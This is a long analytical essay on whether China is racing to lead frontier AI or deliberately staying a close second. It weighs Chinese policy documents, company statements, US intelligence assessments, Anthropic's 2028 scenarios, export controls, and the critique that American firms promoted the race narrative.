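# Is China racing to lead in frontier AI, or choosing to stay a close second?

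## What the question means and who the actors are

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models that exist at a given time. Chinese models are among the strongest in the world, but Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test results into a single capabilities index, finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months. In late 2026, *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, still put the best Chinese models about six months behind. People who study China disagree about why. Chinese developers may be trying to lead and failing, or following on purpose because following is cheaper. They may be competing mainly for something other than the best model, or they may lack the chips.

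Two American decisions depend on the answer, and one concerns chip sales to China. The United States and its allies use export controls to limit sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, but in January 2026 Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. If a shortage of chips keeps Chinese developers in second place, each shipment shortens the American lead. If they or their government have settled for second place, or care more about something else, the controls cost American firms revenue to protect a lead those firms would probably hold anyway. Even developers content with second place, though, could use extra chips to follow more closely.

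The other decision is whether to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, beyond which Chinese projects would pull ahead. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Amodei also assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed if the Americans slowed. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, disputes that assumption. It compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who uses far less energy by riding behind the leader, out of the wind, and so has less to gain if the leader slows. This argument concerns what Chinese labs could do, and leaves open whether they would choose to overtake a slower America.

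### AGI and the Chinese term for it

Much of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary. ChinaTalk's staged debate over whether China is racing to build AGI uses a demanding definition, under which AI must surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, sets the threshold at more than 80 percent of human capabilities. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field.

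Some people expect superintelligence to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. If they are right, a lead of a few months could widen quickly, and choosing to stay second would be much riskier than in most industries.

The term Chinese officials use, 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), can mean either AGI as just defined or general-purpose AI, which handles many tasks, unlike a specialised system such as a face-recognition program. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, first promoted 通用人工智能 in the official summary of an April 2023 meeting, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translates the line as a call to attach importance to "general artificial intelligence". The English report from the state news agency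 Xinhua, *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023), uses "artificial general intelligence", and Global Times (2023), another state outlet, uses "universal artificial intelligence".

Chinese explanations of the phrase support both readings. People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, contrasted general-purpose with specialised AI in an article a couple of months after the meeting and described the general kind as in its "early stages", according to ChinaTalk. Economic Daily, a state-run paper, defined it as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", in Heide's translation, which seems to describe more than a versatile chatbot. The translator of *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put into English, judges that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI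 that resembles human cognition.

What Beijing appears to have promised depends on how 通用人工智能 is translated. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a clause about exploring development paths for it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In an online discussion of the clause, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant read it as a commitment of state resources, and another replied that "general-purpose" was probably the better translation. CSET's default translation seems safer for official texts, unless the surrounding words describe human-level machines. Company founders are often clearer about what they mean, as with Wu's 80 percent.

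### The party-state and the companies

The Chinese Communist Party directs the government, and the two together make up the party-state. Xi Jinping leads the Party as general secretary and chairs its Politburo, whose 24 members come from the Party, the government and the military. According to AEI's *China's AI Strategy*, the Politburo spends half a day nearly every month studying a topic that Xi has chosen, and in April 2025 the topic was AI.

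The State Council, the executive branch of the government, issued the 2017 plan to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In its later "AI+" policy, it urges virtually every industry to adopt AI between 2025 and 2035. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) turns such plans into action plans and funding rounds. Local governments add their own support. Within weeks of the Politburo's line of April 2023, Beijing's city government published measures to subsidise and pool compute, the computing power (mainly advanced chips) that developers need to train and run models.

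The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, can hold back a product. Baidu, a search company, had a first version of its chatbot ready in March 2023, but waited months for the regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence before the general public could use it.

China's best-known models come from companies, which 80,000 Hours divides into technology giants and start-ups. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts more than 100,000 models that outside developers have derived from Qwen. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has a chatbot with about 380 million monthly users. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat.

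DeepSeek is the most famous of the start-ups. In January 2025 it released a model that rivalled the best American ones, at a claimed training cost of $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek's only funder at the time was its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, dates from 2019 and has its roots at Tsinghua University. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.ai has been working on its GLM models for longer than almost anyone else in the industry has worked on theirs. MiniMax and Z.ai both went public around the turn of 2026, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the new Five-Year Plan. Huawei is included mainly as a supplier, since it is China's leading designer of AI chips.

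Most of the model developers make their best models open-weight, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. This attracts users but brings in very little money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

The state and these companies may not want the same thing. ChinaTalk's debate ends with the objection that "Is China racing to AGI?" presumes a single actor, when some founders dream of AGI and policymakers put practical gains first. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his company's goal. This is good evidence of what Liang wants, but it is evidence of what Beijing wants only if officials give him money, chips or political protection because of that goal. A photograph with Xi is weak evidence of such support, since Xi meets many technology companies every year.

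### Three things that "racing" can mean

Some of the disagreement is about what "racing" means. A country can race to build the most capable model before anyone else. It can race to gain the most from AI in industry, exports and military strength, regardless of who builds the best model. Or it can spend heavily and move urgently just to avoid falling too far behind, without wanting to lead.

American Affairs calls Beijing's desire for international leadership in AI "beyond dispute". The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) denies that China is in a race for AGI. Both can be right, because leadership in AI can mean far more than having the top model. Commentators differed in a similar way over the Politburo's April 2025 study session. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the session concluded that it was "game on for AI supremacy",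 while another, Helen Toner of CSET, observed that the official summary mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence.

A second confusion is between what an actor wants and where it ends up. In early 2025 no Chinese company had a cluster of 100,000 AI chips of the kind that American companies were building. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate blames export controls and says that Chinese firms would build such clusters if they had the chips. The skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them over small, underused sites, so what it lacked was conviction. We can't tell which of them is right from the lack of large clusters alone. Chinese statements of modest aims made since the controls began don't settle it either, because a country that can't get to the front has an obvious reason to say that it never wanted to.

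### Four readings and what each predicts

Four explanations of China's position recur in the literature.

- Racing to lead: Beijing and its companies are trying to build AGI first and have not managed it yet, a view close to that of the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which describes AGI as a top-priority project of the Party's technology planners.
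- Deliberate close second: China could contest the lead but lets American companies pay for discovery and then copies quickly at lower cost, a position that CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* approaches when it describes narrower Chinese investments meant to avoid the risk of a bubble.
- A different contest: China is competing over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, as Kyle Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, and its lag at the frontier is a side effect.
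- Forced second: Chinese labs trail because they lack the means to lead, whatever they want, which is roughly the position of Anthropic, where the company writes that compute constraints limit their ability to keep up.

These four options can overlap. A company is both "racing to lead" and a "forced second" if it wants the lead but lacks the means to take it. The opposite of a forced second is a deliberate one, which could have tried for the lead but chose not to. The answer may also differ by actor. For example, a start-up that wants AGI but cannot get chips may work under a government that mostly wants better factories.

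The table sets out what each reading, taken alone, would lead one to expect.

| | Racing to lead | Deliberate close second | A different contest | Forced second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official goals | AGI or the best model as a named goal, with money and dates | Keeping pace at low cost | Adoption, industry, robots; little about AGI | Any goal, with heavy stress on chip self-reliance |
| Company conduct | Big bets on unproven methods, ahead of revenue | Waiting for rivals to prove a method, even with the means to go first | Most effort on products and cheap models | Attempts at the frontier that stall for lack of compute |
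| Use of scarce chips | A few very large training runs | Enough for fast copying, the rest for customers | Spread over many users and industries | Firms take every chip they can get and still cannot match the largest runs |
| Gap over time | Shrinks as means grow, with some Chinese firsts | Steady, even when chips are plentiful | Drifts at the frontier; small or reversed in applications | Widens and narrows with chip supply |
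| If the leader slowed down | Press on and pass | Slow down too, and stay close | Carry on much as before | Close some distance, then pass only if the means allow |

Some rows separate the readings better than others. A steady gap of about half a year is weak evidence, because it fits both a country that chooses to follow and one that wants to lead but whose chips and copying happen to keep it at that distance. Chinese buyers' behavior when chips become easier to get is stronger evidence, but it also needs careful interpretation. When Washington approved the H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, to protect the domestic chip industry. A government in a hurry to have the best model next year would be unlikely to do that, but a government hoping to lead in ten years on Chinese chips might well do it.

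The last row would be the most informative, but it remains largely a thought experiment. ChinaTalk's debate suggests that, in the meantime, outsiders could watch for the government or major investors radically centralising resources while changing their public tone.

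## The case that China is racing to lead

The simplest explanation of China's second place is that its government and companies want first place and haven't reached it yet. People who hold this view know that Chinese officials talk mostly about factories, hospitals and growth, and they have an account of why. In its strongest form the argument goes like this:

1. China's leaders regard AI as a technology that will help decide which great power prevails.
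2. They have set a date, 2030, by which China should lead the world in it.
3. The party-state is mobilising money, laboratories, local governments and companies to meet that date.
4. The heads of several leading Chinese AI companies say that they intend to build AGI.
5. When Chinese officials stress applications, they are therefore describing a route to leadership and not a substitute for it.

Each of the first four steps has decent evidence behind it. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was a strategic lever for winning the global competition in technology. The 2030 date turns up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI, according to Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026). *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy by the American research institute RAND, lists an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, a national network that pools computing power, and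 state-backed labs from Shanghai to Shenzhen. The heads of Alibaba and DeepSeek have both named AGI as a goal.

The fifth step doesn't follow from these four. A government could want to lead the world in AI, spend heavily on it, host companies that hope to build AGI, and still think that leading mostly means using AI well. The argument also needs evidence that Beijing wants the best models.

### Diffusion and AGI as one strategy

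Matthew Johnson made the most detailed attempt to show this in an October 2025 essay for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. He thinks Chinese policy has "two inseparable pillars": breakthroughs at the frontier, and diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy and the state. In his account, diffusion brings growth and political legitimacy fairly soon, while frontier research brings general models that China controls itself, and eventually AGI. Many commentators had taken the State Council's AI+ plan, published shortly before the essay, as proof that Beijing cares about applied AI and not about AGI. If he is right, a government pursuing AGI would also publish a plan focused on uses in places like factories and hospitals.

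Johnson's evidence is a chronology of Chinese policy. In 2017 the State Council included theory for "general artificial intelligence" among its research targets. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which was to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. Beijing, Inner Mongolia and Anhui followed with local programmes, and in April 2025 Shanghai issued one that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. That month Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The industry ministry then ordered work on general models for manufacturing, and AI+ followed in August, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson concludes that over these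 eight years AGI moved "from implicit objective to explicit policy goal".

Johnson also answers the objection that the state and the companies want different things. Under what the Party calls the "new national system", the state builds compute centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. Johnson therefore treats a speech by Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal, as a sign of what the party-state now believes. This inference seems hasty, because an executive with cloud services to sell has his own reasons to say this, and Johnson does not show that officials rewarded Alibaba for setting that goal.

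The chronology makes it hard to argue that Beijing is indifferent to general AI. Chinese officials at several levels have backed 通用人工智能 with money and institutions for years, but it's much less clear that they used the term to mean human-level machines. The competitions Johnson cites in Anhui and Inner Mongolia were for applications of AI. Anhui's drew more than 300 teams, and the organisers in Inner Mongolia used theirs to launch a centre for integrating general AI with industry. That sounds like local businesses finding uses for chatbots and image models, which "general-purpose AI" describes better than "AGI" does.

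The same doubt applies to AI+, the most important document in the chain. None of the passages that Johnson quotes from it contains the term "AGI". He infers the goal from its references to agents and foundation models, and writes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark for modernisation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is critical of the race story, finds no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the same plan. By Johnson's own account, nearly seven years also passed between Xi's two major interventions on AI, a long gap for a project that Johnson ranks among the Party's top priorities.

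My main reservation is about the word "inseparable".

If spending on frontier research and spending on diffusion both count as evidence that Beijing wants AGI, because the two belong together, no Chinese plan or budget could count against the claim. A fair test would look at what officials do when the two goals compete for the same scarce resource, such as chips that could either train one very large model or serve thousands of factories.

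### Party control as a reason for trailing

A racing country may also trail because its own government gets in the way, as *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) argues in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). The article is about Xi's hopes for AI and the Party's fear of disruption. Only the headline mentions an intelligence explosion, which is the runaway growth in ability that some people expect from recursive self-improvement, and the article offers no evidence that Beijing plans to have AI systems build better ones.

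Xi wants AI to help China break away from the growth model of the past 40 years, and he has asked for disruptive breakthroughs instead of small improvements on existing technology. Chinese military planners hope for "leapfrog" technology that would give the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, an overwhelming edge. In June 2024 Xi complained that China's capacity for innovation was still relatively weak and that other countries controlled some key technologies. The Strategist interprets Xi's goal as global supremacy.

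The Party's emphasis on security and control works against Xi. Its data laws put national security ahead of the free flow of data that AI developers need. Its regulators require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Officials also have reason to fear unemployment, since the consultancy PwC estimates that AI and related technologies could displace about 26 percent of existing Chinese jobs over two decades. The Strategist calls the obsession with security a straitjacket that the party-state chooses to wear and could loosen. On this account, China trails because Xi wants both supremacy and control, which would explain the gap even without a chip shortage or a preference for second place.

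This explanation of the gap now looks weak. DeepSeek built its January 2025 model under much the same rules, so censorship evidently doesn't keep a Chinese lab far from the frontier. Companies also adapt to the rules. When researchers at Fudan University tested Chinese models for ideological correctness, ByteDance's came first, and the company's chatbot now has hundreds of millions of users. The article is better evidence of ambition, but that ambition is mostly about what AI should do for the economy and the army, and the article hardly mentions who should have the best model or when.

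### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 and the limits of a slowdown

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) largely takes China's wish to lead for granted and is mostly about how to keep Chinese labs behind. Anthropic writes that the Chinese Communist Party is "highly motivated to establish China as the leading AI power", citing the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and chips. It adds that China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced labs "chasing the frontier".

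Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which it expects AI to have transformative effects. In the first, the US government closes the gaps in its export controls and curbs distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This leaves American models 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the government does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains ground through faster adoption at home, cheap sales abroad and more capable hacking.

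Anthropic's best argument that being first matters also concerns hacking. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Party would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure. One Chinese security analyst compared his country to someone still sharpening swords while the other side mounts a Gatling gun. If the Chinese government shares this view, it has a reason to want even a short lead.

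The second scenario, though, is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the racing argument, because in it China achieves much of what Anthropic fears while its models are still slightly worse. Anthropic partly concedes this. It divides the competition into four fronts (the intelligence of models, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience) and ranks intelligence first, but warns that a large enough advantage in adoption and distribution could outweigh weaker models. It also objects to the word "race", which suggests a finish line. This picture would fit quite well with a Chinese government that wanted the overall advantage and accepted second-best models for some years to get it.

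Amodei's argument that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead needs a stronger claim about China. With a lead of about six months, they can delay by about six months to work on safety. A lead of 12 to 24 months would allow two to four times as much delay. In the 2028 paper, Anthropic warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. On this view, tighter controls on China would give the United States more time to be cautious.

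Amodei's limit is less strict if Chinese labs would slow down too, as ChinaTalk's comparison with the cyclist suggests, or if a government content with second place didn't push its companies to take the lead. But an American policymaker who put the chance that China is racing at one in three might well respect the limit anyway, if they thought a Chinese lead would be a disaster. The argument for the limit can therefore be reasonable as a precaution and still provide very little evidence of what Beijing wants.

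Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It sells access to frontier models, and Chinese developers offer cheaper ones. In the paper, it asks Washington to keep advanced chips from Chinese labs, punish the distillation of American models and promote American AI abroad, all of which would help its business. Anthropic itself suggests that the Chinese officials and state media who call export controls futile are "likely angling to influence US policymakers", and readers can treat Anthropic's claims with the same caution. That caution matters most for the claim about Chinese motives, for which the paper offers little evidence besides the spending.

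### What American government bodies have concluded

American intelligence agencies have less of a commercial stake in the question. In its annual threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2025) wrote that China "almost certainly" has a national-level strategy "to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030". "Almost certainly" is among the strongest expressions of probability the agencies use. In the next year's assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and stated without qualification that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030".

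The change of wording could mean that the analysts had grown more confident. It could also mean very little, because Beijing published the 2030 target in 2017, and analysts can restate a public target without estimating its probability. The unclassified text doesn't show whether they also had secret evidence. If they were mostly restating the plan, the assessments aren't independent evidence for the second step of the argument.

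Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 U.S. intelligence passage mentions AGI. In 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said China pursues AI for smart cities, mass surveillance, healthcare, scientific innovation and intelligent weapons. In 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that China was "driving AI adoption at scale" at home and abroad. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that AI had become a more prominent subject by then, but the agencies still describe a bid for influence, mainly through adoption.

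The language of an AGI race is easier to find at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the commission's top recommendation in 2024 was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, by which it meant systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The proposal was about what the United States should do, and someone who believes AGI would be decisive could support it without any evidence that China has a similar programme.

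The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since emphasized other issues. Its main proposal in 2025 concerned quantum technology, though it also covered AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). In its March 2026 paper on open models, the commission argued that Chinese manufacturers generate valuable data as they use AI. It warned that even successful controls on training compute might not stop China from building advantages "rooted in its physical economy".

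One chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers China's bid to control the AI "stack" from "wafer to weights", meaning everything from the silicon in the chips to the trained models. The commission also found that the PLA is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that export controls are the main reason the gap in computing power remains large, according to UA.News' *US Commission* (2026), which cites a CNBC report. A country that wants the whole stack is surely ambitious, but it may care more about self-reliance and market power than about reaching AGI first.

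In a joint report dated two days later, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) was blunter about intent, calling the release of open-weight models "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", backed by state policy and capital. The chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and good enough. The strategy they describe works even with models that are only near the frontier. The American officials most worried about China agree that it wants to win, but many of them seem to mean a contest for markets and dependence.

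### From leading in AI to being first to AGI

RAND accepts that China wants to be the global leader in AI by 2030, and describes the discussion in Beijing as "less abstract" than Washington's and centred on economic and industrial uses. It puts the 2030 goals at an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. China could reach both figures with the world's second-best models if enough companies used them. RAND expects China to remain "at least a close second", and does not suggest that Beijing would see this as failure.

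These aims imply a race for AGI only if Chinese leaders also think AGI is possible fairly soon, expect it to come from ever larger models, and believe the first country to reach it would keep a lasting advantage. According to Transformer, such ideas became popular in American policy circles under President Biden, after the release of ChatGPT, but that doesn't mean Chinese leaders share them.

Johnson's main example of a state-backed institute devoted to AGI is BIGAI. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, doubts that scaling up language models will produce AGI and holds that a true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. Transformer reports that Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, takes a similar view. So Beijing has funded AGI research, but at an institute whose director isn't trying to overtake American labs in language models. China could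 be sincere about pursuing AGI without racing to build the best language model.

Defenders of the racing view reasonably reply that a government can pursue AGI without using the word. If officials want Chinese breakthroughs in general models, and enough of those breakthroughs would add up to AGI, then they are in the race. A state that thought AGI decisive might also prefer not to say so.

Chips and money are harder to hide, however. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state-led attempt to reach AGI through scaling would require. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This gap could reflect either a lack of desire to lead or a lack of means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that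 betting everything on scale would make little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital, and that would be true even of labs that badly wanted to lead.

There is strong evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI broadly, and good evidence that some company founders want to build AGI. But the claim that the Party is trying to reach AGI before the United States rests mostly on inference.

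### Who gains from the race story

Critics have another explanation for why so many Americans make that inference. They say American companies encouraged it. The Transformer article, which draws on a forthcoming paper its writer co-wrote with the academic Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, gives many examples. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

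Other companies used the same theme to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan and invoked it for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

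Companies have used the race story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason for tighter export controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. People who sincerely agree that there is a race can disagree about how to win it, but each company's preferred approach also suits its products. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, though this doesn't seem to have softened the article, which criticises Amodei by name.

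American AI companies' lobbying affects how far to trust them as witnesses, but their warnings about China may still be true. By Transformer's own account, American alarm began when the State Council published its 2017 plan, and Altman's motives have no bearing on what that plan contains. The 2030 target, the state funds, Xi's speeches and the Chinese founders' statements support a wish to lead, even if one sets aside everything American AI firms have claimed about Chinese intentions. Altman's claim of a Chinese Manhattan Project has less support. The official who looked into it was unpersuaded, and years later there is still no sign of the centralised compute that such a project would need.

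Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing it could make it true. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If American talk has that effect, signs of Chinese urgency since 2025 could come from either a long-held ambition or a reaction to Washington. The goal of leading by 2030 is older than most of the American talk, so Beijing can't have got it from Silicon Valley.

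## The case that Beijing prefers to be a close second

China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that goal doesn't specify who should pay for the research in the meantime. Beijing could hope to lead eventually and still be glad that American companies build each new generation of models first. Or it could be content to stay second indefinitely, as long as the gap stays small. Only the latter would be a preference for second place, but the two attitudes are easy to confuse because "second" can mean entering a field second or finishing second.

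### Why following might pay

The first argument for following is that developers at the frontier pay for many experiments that lead nowhere, and a follower can skip most of them once it has seen what worked. DeepSeek may have become an AI lab because it saw ChatGPT succeed. Around the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. *The Imitation Trap*, an article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven about Chinese labs' dependence on American ideas, cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now.

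Chinese labs also reproduce American results quickly. The same article estimates that Chinese equivalents of a new American model or feature arrive roughly four to six months later, partly because some labs train on the American models' outputs.

The leader in frontier AI has little time to earn back what it spent. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin argues that AI models are becoming commodities, cheap and easy to swap for one another. In 2025, the most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month. The Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American models, at about a tenth of the price. Some small Qwen models can run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier. Graylin concludes that the advantage moves from whoever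 builds the best model to whoever uses AI most effectively across an economy.

A follower might also avoid the worst of a financial crash. Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with government officials, compared the American AI boom to the dot-com bubble in a September 2025 essay. He expects speculation to reach "hysteria" sometime between 2026 and 2030 and then collapse. He advises investors to hold gold, silver and Chinese currency until then, and afterwards to buy into the projects that survive. A government could apply the same advice to research. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, points out in her introduction to the translated essay that China may have its own AI bubble, in an economy that tolerates inefficiency and falling profits.

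Staying second could also help China avoid accidents. If a new kind of model does something dangerous, the first company to build it will probably discover the problem, and a follower can fix the problem before releasing its own version. This helps only if the follower learns what went wrong and the damage stays local. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of agreements to restrain AI, models a generic follower that faces the same types of hazard as the leader and reduces them only through its own safety knowledge. A country that copied the abilities of American models but ignored the safety research would gain little from going second.

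Finally, a follower can spend what it saves on other things, such as getting AI into factories. Kai-Fu Lee, an entrepreneur in Beijing, thinks China will be better placed than America when AGI arrives because it will already have the applications, agents and hardware to use it, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that leads are short. The monthly changes among Cursor's users could be American companies overtaking one another. Graylin puts the gap between the two countries at two to three months, well below the six or seven months that 80,000 Hours and Epoch AI give. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, and that commentators often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. A follower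 can also lose its position quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index when it came out in July 2026, but had dropped to ninth by mid-September as newer American models appeared, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The savings from following are also less certain than they look. *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) reports that private investment in American AI was about twelve times the Chinese figure around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough. If a Chinese start-up could never have raised that much, its lower spending isn't a saving from following.

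### Who says that Beijing is following on purpose

Very few people make the strong claim that China could contest the lead and has decided not to. The most likely example is Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University who helped found Z.ai. The Economist reported that on 8 May 2025 Tang published an article in Qiushi, the Party's most authoritative journal, "advocating China be a fast follower of American innovation".

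People's Daily did publish an article by Tang on that date, quite possibly the one The Economist meant, but it reads very differently. Tang wrote that Chinese models were speeding up their move from running alongside the leaders (并跑) to leading (领跑). He conceded that some American models were ahead in general ability, but he wanted China to build original technology aimed at AGI, to control everything from chip design to training software, and to work out how people could supervise a superintelligence. He came closest to the fast-follower idea at the end, where he wished for models that are "more agile, more economical and more intelligent". Unless Tang published another, quite different article that day, he belongs with the people who want China to lead.

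Huang Ping, who teaches public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, comes closer to this view. In a September 2025 essay, which Sinification translated as *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he writes that China should not share America's goal of winning. He argues that "not losing" would essentially be a win for China, and that it should keep pace in the most urgent technologies and avoid being left behind, without "blindly" trying to overtake.

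Huang's reasoning closely resembles the argument for following. He thinks China is weak at going "from 0 to 1", meaning original breakthroughs, and strong at going "from 1 to 10", meaning improving a technology and selling it at scale. He also argues that foreign governments can block technologies such as advanced chips, but not the basic research behind them. He therefore sees no need for China to bet on fundamental breakthroughs in the short term.

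But this is one academic's advice, and much of it criticizes what Beijing is already doing. Huang says that anxiety over foreign "chokepoints" has led policymakers to prioritize basic research, and that many applied projects now receive large sums under that label. He also warns against pursuing complete self-reliance. These criticisms suggest that China's leaders are aiming for more than not losing.

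In his essay, Di instead argues that Beijing should use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get every country other than China and the United States to adopt Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary". He compares China's free, open models to Mao Zedong's civil-war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", which meant gaining strength in the periphery before challenging the centre. Those other countries are the countryside in this comparison. Di believes that the data and money of their six billion people will decide the contest, because whoever has both can improve faster.

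Mao's strategy ended with the capture of the cities, and Di also wants China to win. He promises in one heading to explain how, and he expects China to go on the counterattack in chips within five years. He cares little about who has the best model this year because he suspects that the "singularity" the Americans are chasing may never arrive. He is willing for China to trail in a contest he thinks is the wrong one, but he doesn't want it to come second.

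Graylin doesn't claim that Beijing planned any of this. In his account, Chinese companies compete with each other far more than they coordinate, and each had its own reason to publish its models. Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its work. He writes that even the Chinese government knew little about what DeepSeek had achieved before January 2025. But he adds that the state can steer these companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake.

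Other writers who put China second are making forecasts. The best-known is RAND's June 2025 prediction of "at least a close second", which allows for China doing better. RAND thinks China wants to lead, but that a shortage of computing power holds it back while private competition and state money push it forward. A contributor to a discussion published by the Lowy Institute expects that Chinese labs could follow closely even if American labs reached superintelligence, and describes them as "doggedly in pursuit", which suggests that they want to catch up.

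According to CSIS, China believes that narrower investments will raise productivity without risking a bubble. That explains why Beijing might not want to match American spending, but a country can avoid a bubble and still hope to get ahead. Ngai and Leung describe Chinese AI companies as "leaner by necessity", which suggests that the companies did not choose to be lean.

Little direct testimony supports the claim that Beijing has chosen second place. But governments don't always announce their strategies, and following could be a sensible policy even if no official has ever called it one. Economists have spent decades studying when following makes sense.

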